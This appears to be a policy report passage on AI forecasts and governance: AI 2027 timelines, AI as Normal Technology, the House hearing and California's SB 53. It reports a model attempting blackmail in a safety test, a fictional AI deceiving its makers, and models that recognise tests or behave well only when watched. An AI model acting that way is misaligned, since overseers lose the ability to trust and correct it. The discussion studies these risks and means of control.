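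Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecast dates several times. Their main milestone is now the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. This is slightly easier to reach than the "superhuman coder" milestone they used in 2025.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
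| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

Reporters treated the December revision as a retreat. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) gave the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributed the later dates to physical limits included in the new model, such as shortages of electricity and chips.

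Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the time horizons of new models had kept growing quickly, so Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required task length from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together, these changes make the date in the simple calculation above more than two years earlier. METR's data supported the shorter doubling time, but the shorter task length was a matter of judgement.

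The summer update made the forecasts slightly earlier still, and another update followed in November 2026, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz disagreed with the group, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent, which implies that the group puts it at 50 percent or higher. The original scenario has this milestone arriving in August 2027. The group's forecasts have therefore moved years later than the scenario and then most of the way back, all in about 20 months.

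Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a median that moves by a year and a half on a few months of data is of little use to planners. The spread of probabilities is more useful. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting in 2026, gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035, leaving a 20 percent chance that it takes longer. Since the summer, all these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival would not prove the forecasters wrong if governments had slowed development.

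### How 2025 and 2026 compare with the story

Progress was somewhat slower than the early chapters of AI 2027 described. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected coding agents to score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best reached about 75 percent that August. In April 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. By the summer the group had raised its estimate to 70 to 90 percent, after dropping some old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

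The chapter for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", has held up best. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. The scenario also put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and the group later estimated the gap at seven months.

"China Wakes Up", the chapter for mid-2026, did much worse. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects and concentrates its computing power in one place. The group concedes that nothing like this seems to have happened, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are less secure than OpenBrain was supposed to be by then. The largest numerical error concerned public attention. The survey question the group had chosen to track showed no increase, but the group thinks that AI has become much more prominent and that the question was a poor measure.

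*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an outside assessment, concluded nine months into the scenario that alignment problems were appearing well before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. There is some support for this, since Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test by mid-2025, whereas the scenario's most serious deception occurs in 2027. However, the two should not count as the same milestone, because Anthropic's researchers had built an extreme situation to provoke the blackmail, while the scenario's Agent-4 deceives its makers during ordinary work.

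The International AI Safety Report found some decline in jobs for junior workers and no effect on total employment. AI 2027 describes a similar job market in late 2026, when young programmers struggle and new kinds of work appear.

These results support the forecasters on the speed of AI progress more than on politics, as Dubach found with Aschenbrenner. They are weaker evidence for the chapters that made the scenario famous, because the claims about an intelligence explosion all concern 2027 and later. A forecaster who expected steady progress and no explosion would have predicted much the same for 2026. Anyone who stretches the timetable to fit a slower pace is assuming that events will keep following the scenario.

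### How far a detailed story should persuade

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence is about 11 percent. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. Other forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations, although that could not be more likely than a break for any reason.

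In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through the details produces specific hypotheses that people can examine. The failed China chapter shows the benefit, since nobody could have shown a vaguer account to be wrong. Much of the plot is also dispensable. For example, the danger of an AI that deceives its makers does not depend on Chinese spies stealing a model in February.

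The title is harder to defend. The story's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, but by publication his estimate was later, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. Readers could find this in the supporting material, but most people remembered "2027". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon") presented the December revision as a postponed doomsday. The Romanian broadcaster, relaying a Guardian report, also quoted Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, who called the scenario a work of fiction.

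In the same report, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a more specific objection. He said AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, whose "enormous inertia" would delay any complete change in society. Narayanan and Kapoor have developed this argument more fully. It is a strong objection to the scenario's robot factories and military takeovers, but a weaker one to its automated research, which happens mostly on one company's computers.

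一色 found AI 2027 close to fortune-telling when he first read it, but recommends it as material for a thought experiment. That seems like the right use for officials too. They can ask whether they would notice if a company had automated its research, and who would then have the authority to stop it, but they should not plan budgets around the scenario's dates.

### Vance and the House hearing

At least one senior official, US vice president JD Vance, has almost certainly read AI 2027. Interesting Times, a New York Times podcast, carried columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo on 15 May 2025 and his interview with Vance six days later. When Douthat brought up the previous guest's prophecies of doom in The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), Vance replied, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the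 scenario, so the identification rests on the order of the guests.

Vance had read "AI 2027" but did not share its forecasts. He expected AI to make most workers more productive without replacing them, and cited bank tellers, whose numbers had grown since the cash machine arrived. He worried more about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He explained that China might not pause, and that Americans could end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

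This reasoning leads to extinction in the scenario's race ending, so Vance either missed the warning or thought the rival danger was greater. He had expressed a similar view before the scenario existed, telling the Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Still, he took the question of a pause seriously, and the scenario may have contributed to that. If so, this would be a weak case of conceptual use, and he did not connect the paper to any decision.

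Some critics complain that AI 2027, like "Situational Awareness", could start a race by talking about one. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution, lists both as works that "hyperstition" the race, or talk it into being. Vance's interview is poor evidence for this charge, since he was already talking about competition with China.

Five weeks later, on 25 June 2025, a House committee discussed superintelligence in unusually direct terms. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that lawmakers had shown an awareness "unthinkable just months ago". The hearing took place less than three months after AI 2027 came out, but no member or witness mentioned the scenario or its authors in the transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), although several members named other sources.

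| Member | Concern | Source on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | AI that breaks free of human control | A clip from *The Matrix*, a report that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a bunker, Anthropic's safety tests |
| Neal Dunn | A model that blackmails an engineer | The newsletter of Jack Clark of Anthropic, a witness |
| Jill Tokuda | China or Russia losing control of their own AI | Testimony by Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network |
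| Seth Moulton | The need for an agreement like the Geneva Conventions | His own newspaper article of two years earlier, on AI in warfare |
| Ritchie Torres | A race to superintelligence, on the model of the Manhattan Project | None |
| Nathaniel Moran | AI that does its own research and development | None |

Moran came closest to the scenario. He said he understood that AI would soon be able to conduct its own research, and asked how the United States could use that ability while keeping it from China. Clark answered that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor, a situation close to the plot of AI 2027. Beall called automated research the "very clear red line". But Aschenbrenner had made automated research central to his essays a year earlier, and AI companies were discussing it openly. Moran or his staff may have read AI 2027, but the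 hearing provides no evidence that they did.

One of the long accounts does appear in the transcript. Clark told the committee to imagine powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase, and Beall repeated it. On this evidence, having a company representative present the idea in person worked better than publishing a scenario and hoping that members would read it.

### AI 2040 and Plan A

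The AI Futures Project next tried to answer Vance's question about China. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments together delay it until 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and describes it as the least bad plan it knows of.

In the plan, the two countries make a verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. They spend the following decade working on alignment while AI development continues at a slower pace. Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about the plan, describes its central proposal as extensive openness about AI research on both sides. Without that openness, each government would fear that the other was cheating.

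The plan lets AI companies keep operating, which makes cheating less rewarding. A country would gain little from a secret project with 100,000 chips while both countries openly ran far larger projects. If they had dismantled the chip industry instead, the same secret project might put its owner ahead.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote another story because a policy can sound sensible until someone works out what would happen a few years in. They call testing a policy this way "scenario scrutiny". The method suits proposals better than predictions, because planners need to know whether a proposal's steps fit together even when nobody can say how likely they are. It can help them find where a treaty might break down, but it is not evidence that the two governments would sign one.

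*Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours faster technological progress, objects to this part of the scenario. It has few objections to the technology in the story, but it considers a deal to delay superintelligence until 2040 an absurd premise and a return to the pause campaign of early 2023. It argues that one absurd premise can discredit a whole scenario. That rule is too strict, because people often recommend things that are unlikely to happen. But the objection is a reasonable one to the plan itself, because the Trump administration would not back even a scientific report that contained no rules, and Plan A would ask it to let China inspect American research.

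On 1 December 2026, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and that Washington should then seek a deal such as Plan A. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, and try to slow China down in the meantime. Lifland's group has also modelled the shorter waiting periods that Amodei proposes.

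## AI as Normal Technology: the case for slow change

About two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published an essay with nearly the opposite forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They do not expect AI to stop improving. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion that AI might be a transformation on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions, which would make it transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. He and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how quickly the change will come and whether people will stay in control of it.

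### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that forecasts often merge. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which may require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. AI 2027 is mostly about invention. Narayanan and Kapoor think invention could speed up a great deal and still have little effect on the economy until the later stages catch up.

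A capable model is not yet a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, where answers are right or wrong. Lawyers also prepare filings, and good lawyers disagree about how to do that. Real-world practice also accumulates slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but took over two decades because developers could expand road tests only as fast as they could do so safely.

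An example from medicine shows the risk of skipping this stage. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew.

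Even when a product works, people still have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that almost a year after ChatGPT users gained access to models that reason step by step, fewer than 1 percent of them used one on any given day.

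### How electricity reached the factory

*AI as Normal Technology* takes its main historical example, the slow electrification of factories, from the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Buteau's summary of David's work, *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, and the changeover lasted into the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*.

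The delay occurred because factories had to be reorganized to gain much from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through belts and shafts. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts saved little. The large gains came when factories gave machines their own motors and arranged the machines in the order of production. This required new buildings, different hiring and training, and more autonomy for workers. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked. David linked the spread of these smaller motors to a five-percentage-point acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s.

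Electricity overtook steam about 38 years after Edison's station opened. The same delay after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in late 2060, or in late 2041 if AI spread twice as fast. These dates are only illustrations, because the analogy can't predict how fast AI will spread. Most companies use AI that runs in someone else's data centre, so they don't have to rebuild their premises first. They do have to rearrange the work, which took factory owners decades. But a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, might plan and carry out much of its own adoption. The historical record has no example of that, and much of the dispute with AI 2027 depends on whether AI could do it.

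### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's *capability* (what it can do) from its *power* (its ability to change its environment). Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare an AI system with people who use AI, and they doubt that the system will be meaningfully more capable in most areas.

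Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps, in which a capable system first gains power and then uses it against people. Alignment researchers who expect superintelligence mostly work on the second step, while Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first. For example, a company could let an AI prepare payments but not send them, following the cybersecurity rule of giving each user only the access a task needs. Other methods include audits, automatic shut-offs, and designs that let people reverse what the AI has done. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because the reviewer would soon start approving them without checking.

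Supervision of this kind would become a large part of human work. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, and many factory workers now monitor machines that do it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar change in office work, with people spending more time specifying what AI should do and checking the results. They think most businesses will choose this arrangement themselves, since badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. For example, the self-driving car company Waymo was cautious and did better than its rival Cruise, which lost its licence. They admit that social media went differently, because harm is much harder to trace to a company's algorithm than to a company's car.

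Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the fear that an AI told to make paperclips might take over the world to make more. They argue that such a system would have had simpler jobs long before anyone gave it real authority, and that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would go back to its designers. This answers the worry about an AI that takes orders too literally, but not the worry about one that behaves well only while people are watching. They call deception an engineering problem and point out that AI can help detect it. The International AI Safety Report has since found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a good record in minor jobs is weaker evidence than they suggest. Limits on an AI's access don't depend on its honesty, but companies would have to keep those limits in place even when removing them would save money.

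The essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. The International AI Safety Report describes trivia experiments in which AI was more persuasive than people, which casts some doubt on the second prediction. But changing a trivia answer is not a serious sacrifice, so the experiments do not settle the question.

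### Resilience as a policy

Policymakers who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence may want to limit who can build advanced AI, through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach *nonproliferation*, after the treaty on nuclear weapons. They think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would have to adopt increasingly harsh measures.

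"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restricting AI could increase the risks the paper considers most likely. If AI is a normal technology, the main danger is that people and companies will use it to exploit others, and restrictions would give a few companies or officials more power to do that. A market with few models would also be fragile, since one flaw could affect thousands of products. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

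Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to prevent biological attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI. They would also pay people to report software flaws, and help schools and hospitals find flaws in their own systems, to protect against cyberattacks. Most of the programme, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, makes sense whoever is right about superintelligence. The exceptions are measures that promote competition, such as making models freely available. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend them cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

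In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the thesis's economic claims but rejected its claims about safety. He thought the risks justified extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies can sell. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. But they argued that restrictions would gain only a few months, because freely available models follow the best ones closely. They also recalled that in the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

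The concession creates a problem for resilience. The diffusion argument expects organisations such as hospitals, schools and power companies to change slowly. An attacker can download a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital has to find the money, hire the staff and replace old equipment. A delay of a few months could therefore help defenders a good deal, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could provide one. They also acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the US federal government is bad at this. As of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, which both camps support.

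### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

Scott Alexander disputed six of the essay's claims in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He denied that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control AI without aligning it. He was also surprised that the essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles lie outside the AI, in the time it takes to test products and change organisations, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI did learn to improve itself.

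The two sides also disagreed about how close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Alexander argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that forecasting ability comes from data, training and tools, and that a good team with simple software may already extract most of the useful information in the data. There might be room for improvement, as Alexander argued, but finding out how much would require testing AI against such a team.

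In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the AI 2027 team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop that July, where participants from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The five writers agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI must not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The three from AI 2027 gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their view will have failed.

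Both sides expected AI to match the best experts on most existing tests, possibly by 2027 or 2028, so high benchmark scores cannot show which side is right. Their arguments suggest better indicators.

| Observation | Result that would favour AI 2027 | Result that would favour slow change |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Progress accelerates sharply once AI does all the research | Progress speeds up modestly because researchers still need data from the outside world |
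| Learning a job | A model masters new work without long trials in the workplace | Each industry needs its own products and trials |
| Reliability | AI copes with rare problems well enough to work unsupervised | AI passes tests but still fails at errands such as booking a flight |
| Firms | Companies hand over whole jobs soon after AI can do them | Companies take many years to reorganise |

Both camps predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction now seems too cautious given the mathematical proofs of 2026, although people helped to guide some of that work.

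### What the evidence of 2026 supports

More than a billion people now use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The number of users is only weak evidence against the thesis, because it doesn't measure how many hours people use AI or what they use it for. The change in programming is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because an entire occupation has altered its daily work within a few years. According to their newsletter's list of essays, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in June 2026 that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not, and in August that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Software companies understand AI unusually well and face few legal barriers to using it, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, the first signs will probably appear in the software industry.

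In some workplaces, individual workers have changed faster than their employers. Rinehart describes an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, in which those who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email but just as much time in meetings. A worker can answer email differently without asking anyone, but cutting meetings requires colleagues to agree. The new tool was therefore added to existing ways of working, much as factories first used electric motors to turn their old belts.

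Studies of whole firms find smaller effects. Danish researchers surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces and matched their answers to employment records. AI saved 2.8 percent of working time on average and had no measurable effect on pay or employment in any of the 11 occupations studied. A study of more than 12,000 European and American firms found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent without reducing the number of jobs. Medium-sized and large firms gained most, and small ones showed no significant effect. Firms that spent more on software and training also gained more, as the history of electrification would suggest.

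The labour data are mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6 to 9 percent among older workers. The Budget Lab at Yale found no strong evidence in other data that AI had affected employment. One possible reason for the difference is that exposed occupations also differ from others in ways besides exposure, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic.

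This evidence supports slow diffusion so far, but it is a weaker guide to the future. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do a day's programming, and careful studies will always lag behind a technology that changes within months. Stable employment figures are also consistent with AI 2027, which predicts a fairly normal economy until strong AGI arrives. In July 2026, without waiting for clearer figures, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now", as Görgen (2026) reported in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

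### What the authors have conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. In September 2025 they said they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, because new features now reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. In May 2026 the abstract of Narayanan's talk at Stanford, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work*, described the automation of most cognitive labour as a possibility "worth taking seriously".

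That July, in a lecture titled *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He added that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. Because the framework holds only if AI does not start to improve itself rapidly, policymakers cannot use it to judge whether that will happen.

Kapoor and Narayanan now treat that question as one for research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), they and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement and how fast AI spreads. They still expect organisations to set the pace, but they write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change".

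### Who has used the argument

Rinehart's testimony shows how easily similarity can be mistaken for influence. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and he told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026 that the gains from AI depend on slow reorganisation, using electrification as an example. He did not name Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He cited David's 1990 paper, which the essay also cites, so the resemblance probably comes from a shared source. He asked Congress for better data on how AI changes work, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want. He also asked for plans covering several possible futures, a method closer to that of AI 2027.

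The essay's vocabulary has reached material written for officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) presents three views of AI: that it is hype, that it may lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but ultimately "normal" technology in which people and institutions remain the key actors. The third is very close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. A briefing book can lead to conceptual use, but it is not an example of it. Narayanan has also presented the argument to development officials at a World Bank conference, though this did not commit the bank to anything.

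A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell predicted that "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase for policy specialists, and noted that the paper's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require more transparency, fund defences and strengthen the safety net, but an official who has heard only the phrase might take it as a reason to do nothing. Bommasani, their partner in the new nonprofit, had already helped turn similar ideas about transparency into advice for a government, as a lead writer of California's report on frontier AI.

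## The California frontier AI report and the law that followed

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require more transparency from AI companies, and California became the first American state to require it for the most capable models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked outside experts for advice. Wiener then used their report to write the narrower transparency law, SB 53.

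### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to secure such a model against theft and be able to shut it down completely before training it. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the list of models covered. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

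Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. So did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which called its defeat a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The technology industry lobbied intensely against it (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened, an unusual step on a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

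In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also opposed applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, and wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading.

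SB 53, which he signed a year later, shares the first of these faults. It covers only models above the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The main difference is that it requires less of them, so the burden on industry probably mattered more to the veto than the message suggests.

### The expert group and its draft

Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025. Bengio and Narayanan, who have very different expectations of AI, both reviewed it. The group then received more than 60 public comments, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society groups.

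Some commenters thought the draft compared AI companies unfairly with tobacco and oil companies, since AI developers already published safety reports. Others disagreed about whether computing power was a useful threshold. The final version of 17 June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), added newer evidence of risk and discussed models that companies use internally before release. It also strengthened the draft's criticism of thresholds based only on computing power. For its account of the risks, the group relied on the International AI Safety Report and quoted its description of the evidence dilemma.

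### Why disclosure came first

The group's answer to that dilemma was to make companies produce the missing evidence. Developers know more than anyone else about their models, but they also profit from them. A government that makes them disclose what they know, and lets outsiders check it, can decide later whether stricter rules are necessary. Bommasani and colleagues call this "trust but verify", and they support it with three histories:

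- **Tobacco.** By 1954 a study had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the danger while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single mild line. Litigation eventually forced the evidence out, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.
- **Energy.** A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled warming quite accurately, while the company called such projections speculative in public.
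- **Internet security.** Researchers warned in the 1970s that computer systems were hard to secure. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was difficult to change.

In the third case, nobody hid the evidence. Policymakers had it but responded to single incidents instead of fixing the design, so the example supports acting early more than it supports disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues add that they are not equating the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco or oil companies.

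A more important difference is that the tobacco companies knew what their product did, whereas AI developers often don't know what a new model can do. A company cannot disclose a danger it has not found, which is why Bommasani and colleagues also want outside evaluation. Having to disclose dangers could even discourage a company from looking hard for them, unless someone else is also looking.

Starting with disclosure also assumes there will be time for a second step. California's first annual summaries of AI incidents are due in January 2027. If AI takes over AI research that year, as in the AI 2027 scenario, legislators would have only months to act on them. But requiring disclosure costs little, because companies already produce most of the information for their own use, and the evidence would be useful whether change is fast or slow.

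### The recommendations and the law

Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any bill, but many of their recommendations were specific enough to become law. They cited an index that scored 14 developers on openness. On average, developers scored 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. Terms of service also often let companies ban outside researchers who test their models for dangerous flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for such testing.

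Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who sees the company release a model in breach of its own safety policy may have nothing illegal to report, so the group suggested also protecting people who report dangers, and considering protection for contractors. It advised against basing thresholds on general measures of company size, since a small developer can build a very capable model. It said computing power would work best as a first filter, which regulators could combine with test results or the number of users.

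The table sets these recommendations beside the final text of SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it.

| Recommendation | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Adopted |
| Publish the results of testing before release | Large developers must publish summaries when they release a model | Adopted |
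| Disclose sources of data and effects after release | No clause, though an earlier California law covers training data | Left out |
| Oversee models in internal use | Large developers send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months | Adopted, without publication |
| Strengthen independent evaluation | Developers describe any use of outside evaluators, but need not use them | Weakened |
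| Protect outside researchers who test models | No clause | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers who report danger, and consider contractors | Protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, but not contractors | Weakened |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may report | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
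| Avoid thresholds based on computing power alone or on company size | Uses 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Weakened |
| Keep thresholds easy to change | A state department recommends changes each year, and the Legislature decides | Weakened |

Several of the weaker entries date from the bill's last weeks. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed compulsory audits starting in 2030, protection for contractors, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They mostly kept companies' duties to publish information but removed the means of checking it.

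### Evidence that the report was used

SB 53 is a well-documented case of instrumental use. The law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite the report as reflecting the advances and risks that the act addresses. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote a letter matching clauses of the bill to passages in the report and identifying one sentence of the report as the basis for a numbered provision.

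The sequence of drafts supports this. On 28 May, before the final report appeared, the Senate voted 37 to 0 for an earlier version that dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener amended the bill in July to include the report's findings. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, also echoes the report. Bommasani and colleagues had hoped California would provide a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders", and Newsom called the law a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

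The report supplied fewer new ideas than these documents imply, because SB 1047 had already included safety plans, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Its larger contribution was probably political, since Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence and Wiener could return with recommendations from the governor's own experts.

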